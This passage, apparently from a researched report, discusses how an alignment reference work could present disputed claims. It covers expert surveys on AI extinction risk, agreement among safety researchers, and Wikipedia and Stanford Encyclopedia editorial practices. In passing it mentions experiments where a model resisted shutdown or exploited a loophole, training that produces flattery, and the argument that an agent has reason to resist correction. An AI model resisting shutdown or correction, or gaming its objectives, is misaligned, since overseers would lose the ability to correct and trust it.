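The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future* reports a split over who will be able to build frontier AI in 2035. 46% of the experts expected the ability to stay with a few actors, 54% expected it to spread to dozens of states and other groups, and few chose anything in between. The council suggests that one camp expects progress to keep depending on ever larger and costlier models, while the other expects breakthroughs that make powerful models cheap. If so, the crux of the dispute, the question whose answer would change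 people's conclusions, is how much frontier models will cost.

The extinction estimates in the AI Impacts survey cluster at low figures, with a long tail of higher ones, unlike the answers in either made-up case. The median and the share of answers above 10% therefore describe them reasonably well.

### How often safety researchers agree about research

Many sentences in a reference work, such as "interpretability is a promising approach", rest on the judgement of a few specialists. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how closely specialists agree on such judgements. They used an AI model to write proposals for safety research and recruited experienced safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers independently scored each group of proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores.

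Before discussion, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, when chance would give about 50%. After discussion, agreement rose to 68%, counting only preferences held with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher with the other discussion pair, so the increase can't come only from partners persuading each other. They then kept only the 92 comparisons in which the proposals were at least two points apart, and estimated that a human would match the label in these 77% of the time.

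The 77% therefore describes clear cases, and an editor who quoted it as the usual rate of agreement among safety researchers would overstate how much they agree. If every comparison had a right answer, and two researchers each found it independently with probability *p*, they would agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Agreement of 53% would then mean that each researcher is right about 62% of the time, 68% would mean 80%, and 77% would mean about 87%. However, some comparisons may have no right answer.

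According to the transcripts, some people differed because they disagreed about how well a technique would work, and others because they had misread the proposal. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* estimated that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, so more time might bring more agreement. One specialist's opinion that an approach is promising is weak evidence that another would agree. Two reviewers who read separately, compare notes and then state their confidence will give an editor a much better idea of what other specialists would say, and will catch misreadings. AI models are not yet a good substitute for these reviewers, since the best one Baig and colleagues tested matched the labels 60% of the time.

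### Whose opinion counts?

Most alignment researchers can hold a view that only a minority of machine-learning researchers share. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers at an invitation-only summit on existential risk estimated the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25%, and about three quarters said 14% or more. Fewer than half of the AI Impacts participants who answered the first version of the question said 10% or more. Whether "most experts think the risk is at least 10%" is true therefore depends on which group is counted as the experts.

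Other groups are further apart still:

| Who answered | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same contest | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| General existential-risk experts in the same contest | Extinction by 2100 | 4.75% |
| Machine-learning authors, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 5% |
| Existential-risk summit, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% |
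| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 40–60% |

The contest figures come from earlier work that Grace and colleagues review, and the group of general existential-risk experts had only 15 people. The Harvard figure is from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which attributes the gap between its respondents and machine-learning authors partly to who chose to attend, and partly to changes in the question and two years of progress in AI.

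Each group's views are worth considering. Machine-learning authors know how the systems work, but only about one in ten AI Impacts participants said they had taken a particular interest in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Alignment researchers know the arguments but are a self-selected group. Superforecasters have track records, mostly on questions that resolve within a few years. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* traces academics' reluctance to speculate to the "AI winters", periods when the field had a bad name for overpromising. Some of the difference between the views stated by academics and by the safety community may therefore come from what each is willing to say.

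Pooling the groups doesn't help, because the result depends on how many people are sampled from each. If 70% of 200 alignment researchers hold a view and 30% of 2,000 machine-learning researchers do, a survey of everyone would find 34% support, while a survey of 200 from each group would find about 50%. Neither number describes the opinion of either group. The editor should print the two percentages separately and name the group in the sentence, as in "most authors at six machine-learning venues". The editor should also choose the groups before looking at their answers, to avoid picking one because it agrees with them.

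Whose opinion counts also depends on the claim. Someone who wants to know whether a training method produces flattery should ask the people who run experiments on it. Supporters and opponents of pausing AI development disagree about several things at once. The Trump administration argues that the United States can't pause because China won't, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). That argument relies on a forecast about Chinese policy, on which machine-learning researchers have no special knowledge. The two sides also disagree about how much risk to accept in exchange for earlier benefits. This is a question of values, on which researchers' opinions deserve no more weight than those of anyone else who would bear the risk.

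Polls about pausing AI development seldom ask about the same policy. In 2023, AI Impacts asked participants what speed of progress would make them most optimistic. About 35% preferred slower progress, 27% the current speed and 39% faster. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier development. Opinion may well have shifted in three years, but "slowing or stopping" combines two policies, and an editor would need separate figures for each before writing that researchers support a pause. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that the American public also distinguishes between the two, wanting to slow AI development but not stop it.

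Proposals differ in the same way. The AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, but did not ask it to use them yet. Their statement is a petition rather than a survey, so it doesn't show how many colleagues read it and declined to sign. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% of Americans hold the view in its title. An entry can repeat that finding, but it can't count the 64% as support for a pause, because nobody asked them about one.

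## Writing in one shared voice: Wikipedia's quality and its edit wars

Wikipedia's volunteers have spent 25 years agreeing on how to word articles about disputed subjects. The site keeps a record of almost every edit and discussion, so researchers can study when this approach works. An alignment encyclopedia with a consensus voice would probably borrow Wikipedia's methods, but it would have far fewer editors, and most of them might hold the same views.

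### How editors settle a disputed sentence

Suppose an editor adds "Corrigibility is an unnatural property to build into an AI system" to a Wikipedia article and cites an essay by Yudkowsky. The sentence appears on the site immediately. A second editor thinks it presents one person's opinion as fact. Under Wikipedia's dispute resolution policy, the two of them have several ways to settle the matter, usually in this order:

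1. The second editor looks for better wording and sources. Improving a biased passage is better than deleting it, so the editor might attribute the claim to Yudkowsky and add a researcher who disagrees. If the essay doesn't count as a reliable source, the sentence may have to go.
2. If the second editor deletes the sentence instead, that is a revert. The editor should explain it in the edit summary, a short note that stays in the page's history. The first editor should then answer the objection and not simply restore the sentence. Wikipedia's "three-revert rule" forbids anyone from reverting the same page more than three times in 24 hours.
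3. The two discuss the sentence on the article's talk page. Almost every later step requires evidence of this discussion. As *I Beg to Differ* (2021) describes, editors can also tag the article to show readers that its accuracy or neutrality is in dispute.
4. If they still disagree, they ask for outside help. Wikipedia's *Dispute resolution requests/Guide* recommends an informal "third opinion" for a simple disagreement between two people and a noticeboard, where volunteers help the parties look for a compromise, for a complex one. Other noticeboards deal with neutrality, fringe theories and the reliability of sources.
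5. Either editor can open a request for comment, which invites the whole community to discuss the wording. An editor who took no part may then close the discussion. According to Wikipedia's advice on closing discussions, the closer usually states whether there is a consensus for or against the proposal, or none, and briefly explains why.
6. As a last resort, the Arbitration Committee can issue a binding decision and ban people from editing. But it only takes disputes about editors' behavior. It might ban one of the two for edit warring without deciding whether the sentence should stay.

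The closer of a request for comment judges what the participants agreed on and how good their arguments were under Wikipedia's rules, so the result depends heavily on who took part. Nobody in this process has the authority to rule on whether corrigibility is unnatural.

Most edits never cause a dispute. Editors reverted about 300,000 of the around 7 million edits people made to Wikipedia in January 2024, or roughly 4%, according to *HelloFresh* (2024). Many reverts only remove vandalism.

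The disputes that do reach a request for comment often end without a decision. Im and colleagues analysed 7,316 requests from English Wikipedia, published as the dataset *rfc.sql* (Im, 2018), and interviews with ten of the people who close requests most often. Editors formally closed about 57% of the requests, according to MIT News' *Why some Wikipedia disputes go unresolved*. Roughly another 9% ended informally because the participants largely agreed, and the remaining third lapsed with no resolution.

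Some requests lapsed because they opened with an unclear or deliberately biased proposal, and others because they turned into quarrels so long that nobody wanted to read and summarise them. Some topics were too obscure to interest outsiders, which would be a serious problem in alignment, where few people understand the dispute over corrigibility without having taken a side. When a request lapses, the article usually keeps its existing wording, written in the same confident voice as everywhere else.

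A stronger arbitration committee doesn't necessarily help. *Evaluating arbitration and conflict resolution mechanisms in the Spanish Wikipedia* (2014) reports that Spanish Wikipedia's editors dissolved their committee in 2009 because they thought it resolved too few conflicts to justify keeping it. It had taken an average of 44 days to close a case. A small encyclopedia could settle disputes faster by giving one editor the final say over content, but its shared voice would then partly be that editor's voice.

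### How accurate are the articles?

In the best-known test of Wikipedia's accuracy, in 2005, the journal *Nature* sent experts pairs of science articles from Wikipedia and *Encyclopædia Britannica* without telling them which was which, and got usable reviews of 42 pairs. The experts found four serious errors in each encyclopedia. They also found 162 other errors, omissions and misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or about 3.9 and 2.9 per article.

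Britannica demanded a retraction in 2006. It complained that *Nature* had sent reviewers only excerpts of some articles, combined others, and then counted material as missing when the full articles covered it. It also disputed many of the alleged errors. *Nature* refused, and argued that because the reviewers didn't know the source of each text, their mistakes should have affected both encyclopedias alike. This answers the complaint about the reviewers' judgement better than the complaint about the excerpts.

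Later studies mostly favor Wikipedia. Hill and Shaw (2020), in *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History*, review attempts to repeat the comparison with larger samples. These attempts suggest that Wikipedia typically surpasses general encyclopedias over time. Other researchers have run similar tests on narrower subjects, including drug information and mental disorders. Hill and Shaw conclude that Wikipedia's content is high in quality, though it treats many topics superficially.

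These results are encouraging for an alignment editor who wants to describe published experiments in a consensus voice. They are less helpful for disputed claims, such as estimates of the chance of human extinction, because reviewers can only count errors when they have a right answer to compare the text with. On such subjects, researchers have looked for bias instead.

### Bias in 3,918 pairs of articles

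Greenstein and Zhu (2018), in *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?*, compared Wikipedia and Britannica on US politics. They began with 111,216 Wikipedia articles that contained the word "Republican" or "Democrat" and removed those about other countries. They then matched the remaining 70,668 with articles in Britannica's online edition as of June 2012 and got 3,918 pairs. Comparing articles on the same subject controls for the partisan language that some subjects attract wherever people write about them.

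Greenstein and Zhu measured slant by searching articles for 1,000 "code phrases" that earlier research had linked to one of the two parties. Republicans tend to say "death tax", for example, where Democrats say "estate tax". An article's slant is negative if its phrases lean Democratic and positive if they lean Republican. Bias is the size of the slant, ignoring its direction. If one article has a slant of −0.3 and another +0.3, their average slant is zero but their average bias is 0.3. An encyclopedia can therefore be balanced overall even if every article is biased.

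Wikipedia and Britannica both leaned Democratic, Wikipedia more so. Wikipedia's articles were also more biased in total, but they averaged 4,113 words to Britannica's 1,778, and a longer article has more room for code phrases. Per word, Wikipedia was slightly less biased, by a margin that Greenstein and Zhu call barely meaningful. Total bias probably matters more to someone who reads a whole article, and bias per word to someone who reads only the opening.

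In 19 of 23 subject categories, the two encyclopedias didn't differ significantly in slant. In the other four, Wikipedia leaned more Democratic than Britannica on civil rights, corporations and government, and more Republican on immigration. The main findings held when Greenstein and Zhu used only the 638 phrases that have a natural substitute. This excluded names such as "World Trade Organization" that a neutral writer can't avoid.

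Among articles of the same length, those with twice as many revisions had a bias about 0.01 lower, and the difference was similar for those with twice as many contributors. Among articles with the same number of revisions, those twice as long had a bias about 0.02 higher. By these estimates, an article twice as long as another would need four times as many revisions to have the same bias. Because these figures compare different articles at one moment, and heavily revised articles may differ in other ways, they don't prove that revising an article makes it more neutral.

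The average Wikipedia article in the sample had 1,924 revisions by 839 contributors but was still more biased than its Britannica counterpart. A few very popular articles raise these averages, so most articles had fewer revisions and contributors. Only the most heavily revised articles were about as neutral as Britannica's.

A specialist encyclopedia is unlikely to come close to these numbers. Suppose an alignment wiki has 300 entries and 50 regular editors. Each editor would have to make more than 11,500 revisions to bring every entry up to the Wikipedia average of 1,924. An entry with 30 revisions would be six doublings short of that average, which would correspond to a bias about 0.06 higher if the trend held at such low counts. Editors can check the real figures in each page's history.

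Greenstein and Zhu warn that their results may not apply to small communities, because people who know each other may find it easier to agree on what counts as neutral and to enforce it. But they also warn companies with internal wikis that a few employees with strong views can dominate a text if few others take part. Both could happen in alignment, where a dozen researchers who trust each other may write a fair summary of their own disagreements and still describe outside sceptics badly.

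An article can be revised many times while some of its sentences hardly change. Zhang (2025), in *Decoding revision mechanisms in Wikipedia*, traced 140,593 revisions of 76,525 sentences in 537 articles related to climate change. Although 48,643 editors took part, each sentence was revised fewer than two times on average. An editor checking how much scrutiny a disputed claim has had should look at the history of that sentence as well as the page's total revisions.

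### What a mixed team of editors needs

The views of the people revising an article also seem to matter. In *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2017) estimated the politics of Wikipedia's editors from how much text each had added to articles on American liberalism and conservatism. They scored each editor from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative) and used the variance of the scores on a page to measure how politically mixed its editors were. An algorithm then rated each article on Wikipedia's six-level quality scale, from "stub" to "featured article".

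In politics, social issues and science, pages whose editors' scores varied more had higher ratings. In politics, an increase of one unit in variance multiplied the odds of a higher rating by 18.57. One unit is a large increase, equal to the difference between a page whose editors all have the same score and a page whose editors are split evenly between −1 and +1. The variance among all editors of political articles was only 0.04. A difference of that size multiplies the odds by 18.57^0.04, or about 1.12. For social issues and science, the same calculation gives about 1.03.

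The study has other limits that call for caution. The algorithm scores articles on features of the text, and an article can be thorough and well organised without being correct. Its scores match human ratings 63% of the time. The political scores are also rough. Shi and colleagues could compare them with the stated party of only 28 editors, and the correlation was 0.35. People who choose to work with their opponents may also be better editors to begin with.

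The talk pages suggest how mixed teams might produce better articles. Editors on these teams argued more, but about fewer topics and with less hostility. They also appealed more often to Wikipedia's rules, especially those on neutral point of view and original research. This fits what editors told the survey team. One described an intense conflict over a page related to homosexuality and conceded that the article was better for it.

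Balance seems to matter, since articles had lower ratings when their editors, on average, leaned to one side. Survey respondents also described lone editors who tried to correct a page that a like-minded group controlled. These conflicts were more bitter and often ended in bans. Inviting a single sceptic to join ten believers in AI risk could therefore make the argument more bitter without improving the entry. Two or three sceptics with enough standing that the others have to answer them would have a better chance of improving it.

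Mixed teams also need rules that both sides accept. In UChicago News' *Politically polarized teams produce better work, analysis of Wikipedia finds*, James Evans, one of the researchers, said that Wikipedia's editors "rely on the laws of the community", and that places without such laws tend to have shorter conversations and poorer results. Wikipedia's administrators can enforce the rules by locking a page or banning someone.

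The hardest condition for a new encyclopedia to meet is that opponents need a reason to work together. Wikipedia has one article on each subject and an enormous readership, so anyone who wants to change what the public reads about climate change has to deal with the page's other editors. A researcher who thinks AI risk is nonsense has no such reason to join a small alignment wiki, and can ignore it or write a blog post instead. The wiki's editors would have to recruit sceptics, and perhaps pay them.

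### Scoring an edit war

Yasseri, Sumi and colleagues (2012), in *Dynamics of conflicts in Wikipedia*, developed a score, M, for how controversial an article is. The score counts only *mutual* reverts, in which two editors have each undone the other's work at least once, because a count of all reverts would include those that remove vandalism.

Each pair of editors gets a weight equal to the smaller of their two edit counts on that page. Vandals rarely last long enough to make many edits, so a pair that includes one has a low weight. Yasseri and colleagues then leave out the pair with the highest weight, so that a private feud between two people doesn't make a page look controversial. They add up the remaining weights and multiply by E, the number of editors who have taken part in mutual reverts:

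M = E × Σ min(N₁, N₂)

Here N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of edits that the two members of a pair have made to the page. Take an invented page on corrigibility with four such pairs:

| Pair | Edits to the page | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 120 and 90 | 90 (left out) |
| Ana and Cy | 120 and 40 | 40 |
| Ben and Dee | 90 and 15 | 15 |
| Cy and a vandal | 40 and 2 | 2 |

The remaining weights add up to 57, and five editors took part, so M = 5 × 57 = 285. Yasseri and colleagues call an article controversial if M is above 1,000, a threshold they chose by comparing scores with human judgements. The score grows quickly when new people join a fight. If two more editors, with 60 and 50 edits, each got into mutual reverts with Ana, the weights would add up to 167, E would rise to 7, and M would rise to 1,169.

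If only Ana and Ben had fought, M would be zero, even if they had reverted each other a hundred times. This makes sense on Wikipedia, where a dispute between two of the thousands of editors is a minor problem. On a small wiki, they may be the only two people who understand the subject, and their dispute may be the whole controversy. *Modeling Social Dynamics in a Collaborative Environment* (2014) cites an independent study that found M among the most reliable ways to identify very controversial articles, but an alignment editor should read the edit histories directly.

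In January 2010, about 12,000 of English Wikipedia's 3.2 million articles (less than 1%) had a score above 1,000. But most of the 3.2 million were very short or had fewer than 100 edits. Among the roughly 223,000 long and busy enough to analyse, about 5% were controversial. Fewer than 100 articles scored above a million.

Controversial articles followed three patterns. Some had one period of edit warring and then settled, some alternated between edit wars and calm, and some never reached even a temporary consensus. Wars can restart because of news events or because new editors dislike what earlier ones agreed on. In a sample of 44 articles about solid facts and concepts, the wars were about 1,300 edits apart on average. An alignment entry with 30 edits may look settled only because the people who would reopen the argument haven't found it yet.

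After reading talk pages, Yasseri and colleagues concluded that "debates rarely conclude on the basis of merit". The most active participants hardly ever changed their minds. Arguments typically ended because an outsider intervened, the participants were exhausted, or one side clearly outnumbered the other. A few pairs of editors often did most of the fighting.

This picture is much bleaker than the one Shi and colleagues give, but the two are compatible. An article can improve while nobody on its talk page changes their mind, because each side removes the other's weakest claims and demands better sources. The danger is that readers will treat the end of the argument as evidence about the subject. If a sentence calling corrigibility unnatural survives because its critics got tired, its survival is not evidence about AI systems.

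### Fights over papers and over words

Citing scientific papers may not prevent such fights over alignment, because Wikipedia's editors also fight over the papers themselves. In *Contested Citations*, Yang, Costas and colleagues (2025) looked for cases where at least two editors added or removed the same paper three or more times within a week. After discarding faulty records and merging overlapping cases, they had 2,221 disputes over 3,514 publications. In a manual check of 100 events, 88 were genuine disputes.

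Such disputes are rare. The 3,514 publications were about 0.3% of those in the comparison, and most disputes lasted less than three days. However, Yang and colleagues looked for rapid changes within a week, so they would have missed slower disagreements. They also didn't follow arguments that moved to talk pages, where some of the short disputes may have continued.

Political science, medicine and history were among the most disputed fields, while mathematics and engineering were among the least. Alignment includes both kinds of work. Editors will probably argue less over a paper that reports how often a model exploited a loophole than over one that discusses what AI companies owe the public.

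Editors disputed a 2019 genetics study of Latin American populations 11 separate times, more than any other paper. They weighed it against a survey and the *CIA World Factbook*, and argued over what it implied about racial identity. In alignment, two editors can similarly accept an experiment in which a model resisted being shut down and still disagree about whether the result applies to future systems. A citation settles what the experimenters observed, but the entry also needs to explain the disagreement about what the result means.

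Free papers attracted disputes sooner than paywalled ones. Yang and colleagues' estimates imply that a year after publication, the odds of a dispute were about 1.4 times as high for free papers as for paywalled ones, and that the gap closed after five or six years. Much alignment research is new and free to read, so an encyclopedia that cites it should expect early challenges. These are good for accuracy if someone has time to deal with them.

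Edit wars and disputes over scientific publications mostly happen in different articles. The article on Jesus has an M score above 8.4 million but had only five disputes over scientific publications. An editor who watches only for edit wars will miss many arguments about evidence.

Slanted wording can be harder to catch than either. In *Editorial governance under pressure*, Formisano, Hine and colleagues (2026) studied Wikipedia's pages on US politicians during the 2024 presidential election. The number of edits and the risk that an edit would be reverted rose sharply around major events, especially on Donald Trump's page. Editors quickly reverted the edits most likely to be bad, but less obvious problems could remain for a long time.

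Formisano and colleagues also classified more than 1,700 edits by hand. Only about 1% contained overt misinformation, and those cases more often involved biased language than false facts. A similar edit in an article on alignment might change "warn" to "speculate" in the sentence "researchers warn that AI could escape control". No fact-checker would object to either verb, and a tool that reverts vandalism would probably let the edit through, so only someone who cares how the sentence describes those researchers would notice the change.

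### When to trust the shared voice

Wikipedia's rules don't protect a page if one group controls how people apply them. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) describes how a small group of administrators took over Croatian Wikipedia between about 2011 and 2020 and introduced far-right bias and disinformation. One example is the article on Jasenovac, a concentration and extermination camp run by Croatia's fascist regime in the Second World War. For years, the article called it a "collection and labor camp" and gave deniers' low estimates of the number of victims the same weight as historians'. When editors objected, the administrators reverted their edits and blocked or banned them.

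Croatian Wikipedia averaged 181 active editors a month from 2016, so it wasn't tiny, and it operated under the same basic principles as every other edition. Serbian Wikipedia, with 318 active editors and similar political pressures, seems to have largely avoided this fate. Drawing on interviews with people in both communities, Kharazian and colleagues suggest that the Croatian edition was vulnerable because it was a valuable target, its administration was not very open early on, and it relied more on personal relationships than on formal rules.

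Someone counting edit wars could have missed the problem, because the edit wars stop once a page's critics are gone. Readers could notice it by comparing the article with the English, German, French and Spanish ones, which all called Jasenovac a concentration and extermination camp. Volunteers eventually got many of the administrators removed. An alignment encyclopedia has no sister editions in which readers could check for mistakes and no larger community to appeal to, so its editors would have to arrange for outside criticism themselves.

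The evidence from Wikipedia suggests what a disputed entry needs before readers can rely on its shared voice, and an editor can check for most of it in an afternoon:

| What the entry needs | Sign that it is missing |
|---|---|
| Repeated scrutiny of the disputed sentence | Nobody but its author has edited or discussed it |
| Active editors on both sides | Nobody who rejects the claim has worked on the entry |
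| Sources that both sides accept | Each side cites its own essays and dismisses the other's |
| Rules that apply to everyone | The people who write the entry can also ban its critics |
| A neutral person to close disputes | Discussions lapse, or a participant declares the result |

Not every sentence needs all five. One careful editor may be enough for the report of the boat race, because readers can check it against the published account. More revisions will do little to improve the claim about corrigibility if they all come from people who already believe it.

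A quiet talk page can mean that everyone agrees or that nobody who disagrees has read the entry. To find out, the editor can send the sentence to a few people who reject the claim and ask whether it describes the dispute fairly. If they suggest small changes, the shared voice is probably fair. If they object to the whole framing, or if the editor can't find critics willing to read it, the entry should at least name who holds the claim. In a young field with few neutral experts, the editor may do better to ask a specialist for a signed entry.

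## Commissioning signed entries from experts

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks specialists to write its entries and holds them responsible for keeping the text up to date. Edward Zalta, a philosopher at Stanford, began designing it in 1995. By summer 2023 the encyclopedia had nearly 1,800 entries online, which makes it the best place to see how such commissioning works and what it requires.

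### From invitation to retirement

Under the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Editorial Information*, editorial board members normally invite people to write entries, though specialists can also propose topics. Authors need a PhD in philosophy or a related discipline and refereed publications on the subject, but a board member who knows a person's work can make an exception. Yudkowsky, who has no PhD, could write an entry on corrigibility only under that exception, and an alignment encyclopedia with the same rule would often need to make such exceptions.

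At least one subject editor or outside referee then reviews the draft. The author has to respond to constructive criticism, and the editors can still reject an entry they invited, as sometimes happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Past Contributing Subject Editors* thanks one editor for work on drafts "that never made it to publication".

Authors can revise their entries in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy after publication, so the encyclopedia saves a fixed copy of everything each quarter for scholars to cite. Its public log, *New in this Archive*, gives the date of each revision and the parts the author changed.

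The fixed copies also let readers check what an author has dropped. The first version of the entry on AI ethics criticised Ray Kurzweil and Nick Bostrom, two writers on superintelligence, for apparently assuming that intelligence is one-dimensional. In the LessWrong thread *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy on AI ethics*, a reader replied that physical fitness isn't one-dimensional either, but we can still roughly compare people's fitness because its dimensions are correlated. The current section on superintelligence leaves the criticism out, though the author may have cut it for other reasons.

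The encyclopedia expects authors to revise their entries every four or five years, and sooner if important research appears or someone makes a valid criticism. Christopher Hitchcock, one of its subject editors, explained in Leiter Reports' *Significant omissions at the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* (2019) that the subject editors usually decide whether a complaint has merit. If it does, they ask the author to address it in the next revision. The principal editor has the final say and negotiates a deadline with the author. If the author misses it, the editors may retire the entry to the archives until the author revises it.

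An editor at the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has the authority to say that an entry is wrong or unfair, which nobody has on Wikipedia, but this makes the outcome depend on the editor's judgement. An editor who shares the author's views on corrigibility might dismiss a good criticism, and the critic couldn't change the text.

A very small staff can run the encyclopedia because software does much of the administration, such as recording who owes work, sending reminders, and showing referees the old and new versions of an entry side by side. Even so, Stanford lists seven grants between 1998 and 2008 totaling about $1.8 million.

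### What a signature adds to a neutral text

To keep its signed surveys neutral, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tells authors to reflect the balance of the literature and identify controversial claims as controversial. They should avoid "I" and "we", even to announce what they will discuss, and cite their own work only occasionally. They also can't use the entry to publish a new reply to an old objection. An author with a new answer to the claim that corrigibility is unnatural would have to publish it elsewhere first.

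The guidelines discourage long runs of "X argues that" and "Y responds that" and ask authors to organise an entry around ideas. A Stanford-style entry on corrigibility might state that an agent with a fixed goal has a reason to resist correction, because a corrected agent would stop pursuing that goal, and then cite whoever made the argument. This is easier to follow than a list of people and their opinions. But a disputed claim followed by a name in parentheses looks much like an established fact with a reference. An alignment editor could use the Stanford style for the steps of an argument and still require attribution in the sentence itself for a disputed conclusion.

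A signature lets readers see where the author is also a party to the dispute. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, the philosopher Vincent Müller's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discusses the "orthogonality thesis", the claim that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. The thesis is part of a standard argument that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. Müller writes that "some authors" find two incompatible notions of intelligence in that argument, and cites a paper by Müller and Michael Cannon. The byline lets readers see that "some authors" includes Müller. Müller also cites Leonard Dung in support of the thesis and thanks Dung for comments on the entry, so at least one person on the other side of this question has read it.

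Stanford doesn't seem to enforce its rules strictly. Müller often writes "we" and cites at least a dozen of his own works, though in a very long bibliography. An alignment editor who wants to limit self-citation should probably set a maximum number.

A signature also lets critics examine the author's other work. In August 2026 the encyclopedia published an entry on capitalism by Chiara Cordelli, a political theorist. The Property and Freedom Society, a libertarian group, soon objected in *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* (2026) that Cordelli is known for criticising privatization and is writing a book that criticises capitalism. It added that the entry never mentions the libertarian economist Murray Rothbard. Cordelli's other work doesn't show that the entry is unfair, and socialists could have raised the same suspicion about a libertarian author. The complaint about Rothbard is more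 useful, because an editor can check how much of the literature on capitalism discusses him and ask for a paragraph on him if much of it does.

According to the encyclopedia, the views in its entries are the authors' own and not necessarily the editors'. A reader who finds a mistake can write to a particular person who is responsible for responding. In experiments on accountability, psychologists have studied whether that responsibility makes authors write more carefully.

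The Stanford Encyclopedia's rule for bibliographies would work badly for alignment. The encyclopedia reserves them mainly for refereed publications and puts preprints in a separate list of internet resources, which in Müller's entry includes the AI Impacts survey and the International AI Safety Report. Much of the alignment literature consists of preprints and forum posts, so a reference work that followed this rule would put a large part of its evidence in the separate list. It would do better to list all sources together and mark the refereed ones.

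### Other ways to recruit experts

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy dates from 1995 and, according to its *About the IEP* page, has over 900 articles, 30 volunteer editors and no funding. Philosophers can offer to write articles without an invitation. Usually two referees review each article without knowing who wrote it, so they can't be swayed by the author's reputation. Concealing the author's identity would be harder in alignment, where referees would often recognise the author from the argument.

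Relying on volunteers can mean accepting less specialised authors. One philosopher, commenting on Leiter Reports (2013), described writing for the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy as a service to the profession, despite not being an expert on the topic, rather than waiting for an invitation from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

Scholarpedia, which the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich started in 2006, combines signed articles with a wiki. Readers can propose changes, but a named expert, the article's curator, decides whether to accept them. The Institute for the Future of the Book noticed early on that few approved articles had been revised much by the public. That may be because the articles were good, or because people see little point in editing a page that belongs to someone else. In alignment, this arrangement would also let a curator who thinks corrigibility is unnatural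 decide whether to accept a critic's correction.

Several projects with similar aims failed:

| Project | Method | Size | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nupedia (2000) | Expert volunteers, seven steps of review | About two dozen articles | Closed in 2003 |
| Citizendium (2007) | Contributors used real names, experts approved articles | About 16,000 articles, fewer than 200 of them approved | Few regular contributors remained |
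| Google Knol (2008) | Anyone could publish a signed article, with no required review | 100,000 articles within months | Closed in 2012 |

Wales later recalled trying to write a Nupedia article about the economist Robert Merton and feeling too intimidated to send it to the finance professors who would review it. If the founder felt that way, other volunteers probably did too. Benjamin Mako Hill, who compared Wikipedia with seven other early online encyclopedias, including Nupedia, thought Wikipedia benefited from making small contributions easy and playing down who had written what.

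According to a passage that Stephen Downes quotes, Sanger founded Citizendium because he thought Wikipedia's egalitarianism had let it descend into "mob rule". Experts at Citizendium could approve articles, but they approved only about one in a hundred. Knol, by contrast, had plenty of signed articles but no editors to choose the authors or referee their work. Google closed it along with other products that hadn't had the impact the company hoped for.

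Both philosophy encyclopedias review entries before publication and have lasted three decades, one of them without any money, so neither review nor a lack of money can fully explain these failures. Professional credit is a more likely explanation, since academics get some for writing an encyclopedia article. The Internet encyclopedia keeps a statement of its scholarly standards for authors to show their universities, and Scholarpedia's authors could list their articles as peer-reviewed publications. Many alignment researchers work at companies or nonprofits, where such credit counts for less, so an alignment encyclopedia should expect to pay them.

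### How far entries fall behind

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has measured how old the works in Stanford's bibliographies are. For a 2019 post on his blog, The Splintered Mind, he used a program to extract the publication year from each line of every bibliography, ignoring works from before 1900. He had done similar counts in 2010 and 2014.

| Year of count | Most-cited publication years | Years between the count and the middle of the peak |
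|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 2000 | 10 |
| 2014 | 1999–2003 | 13 |
| 2019 | 2003–2007 | 14 |

The peak moved forward by only about five years over a nine-year period. The Splintered Mind suggests that this is partly because authors update their entries about every five years and may be lazy about adding new references when they do. Philosophers also have good reasons to cite old books (John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, from 1971, was the most-cited work), and it takes time to find out which new papers matter, so the gap doesn't mean that Stanford's authors are 14 years out of date. But the count shows that recent work is at a disadvantage, even in an encyclopedia that tries hard to stay current.

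Keeping entries up to date takes a lot of work. The Stanford Encyclopedia had 1,778 main entries in summer 2024, according to The Splintered Mind's *Further Reflections on the Most-Cited Works in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* (2025). Revising each one every five years means about 356 revisions a year, or almost one a day. In June 2026, Daily Nous' *Online Philosophy Resources Monthly Update* (2026) listed one new Stanford entry and at least nine revised ones.

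This schedule is much too slow for experimental results in alignment. If an author revises an entry every five years, it takes two and a half years on average for a new result to be included. If a passage goes out of date a year after each revision, readers will find it out of date four fifths of the time. Refereeing adds to the delay. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Help Sheet for Subject Area Editors* allows two weeks to contact referees, six weeks for their reviews, two months for revisions and a week for each of two decisions. That adds up to more than four months if everyone meets the deadlines, and some forecasts about AI have gone out of date in less time than that.

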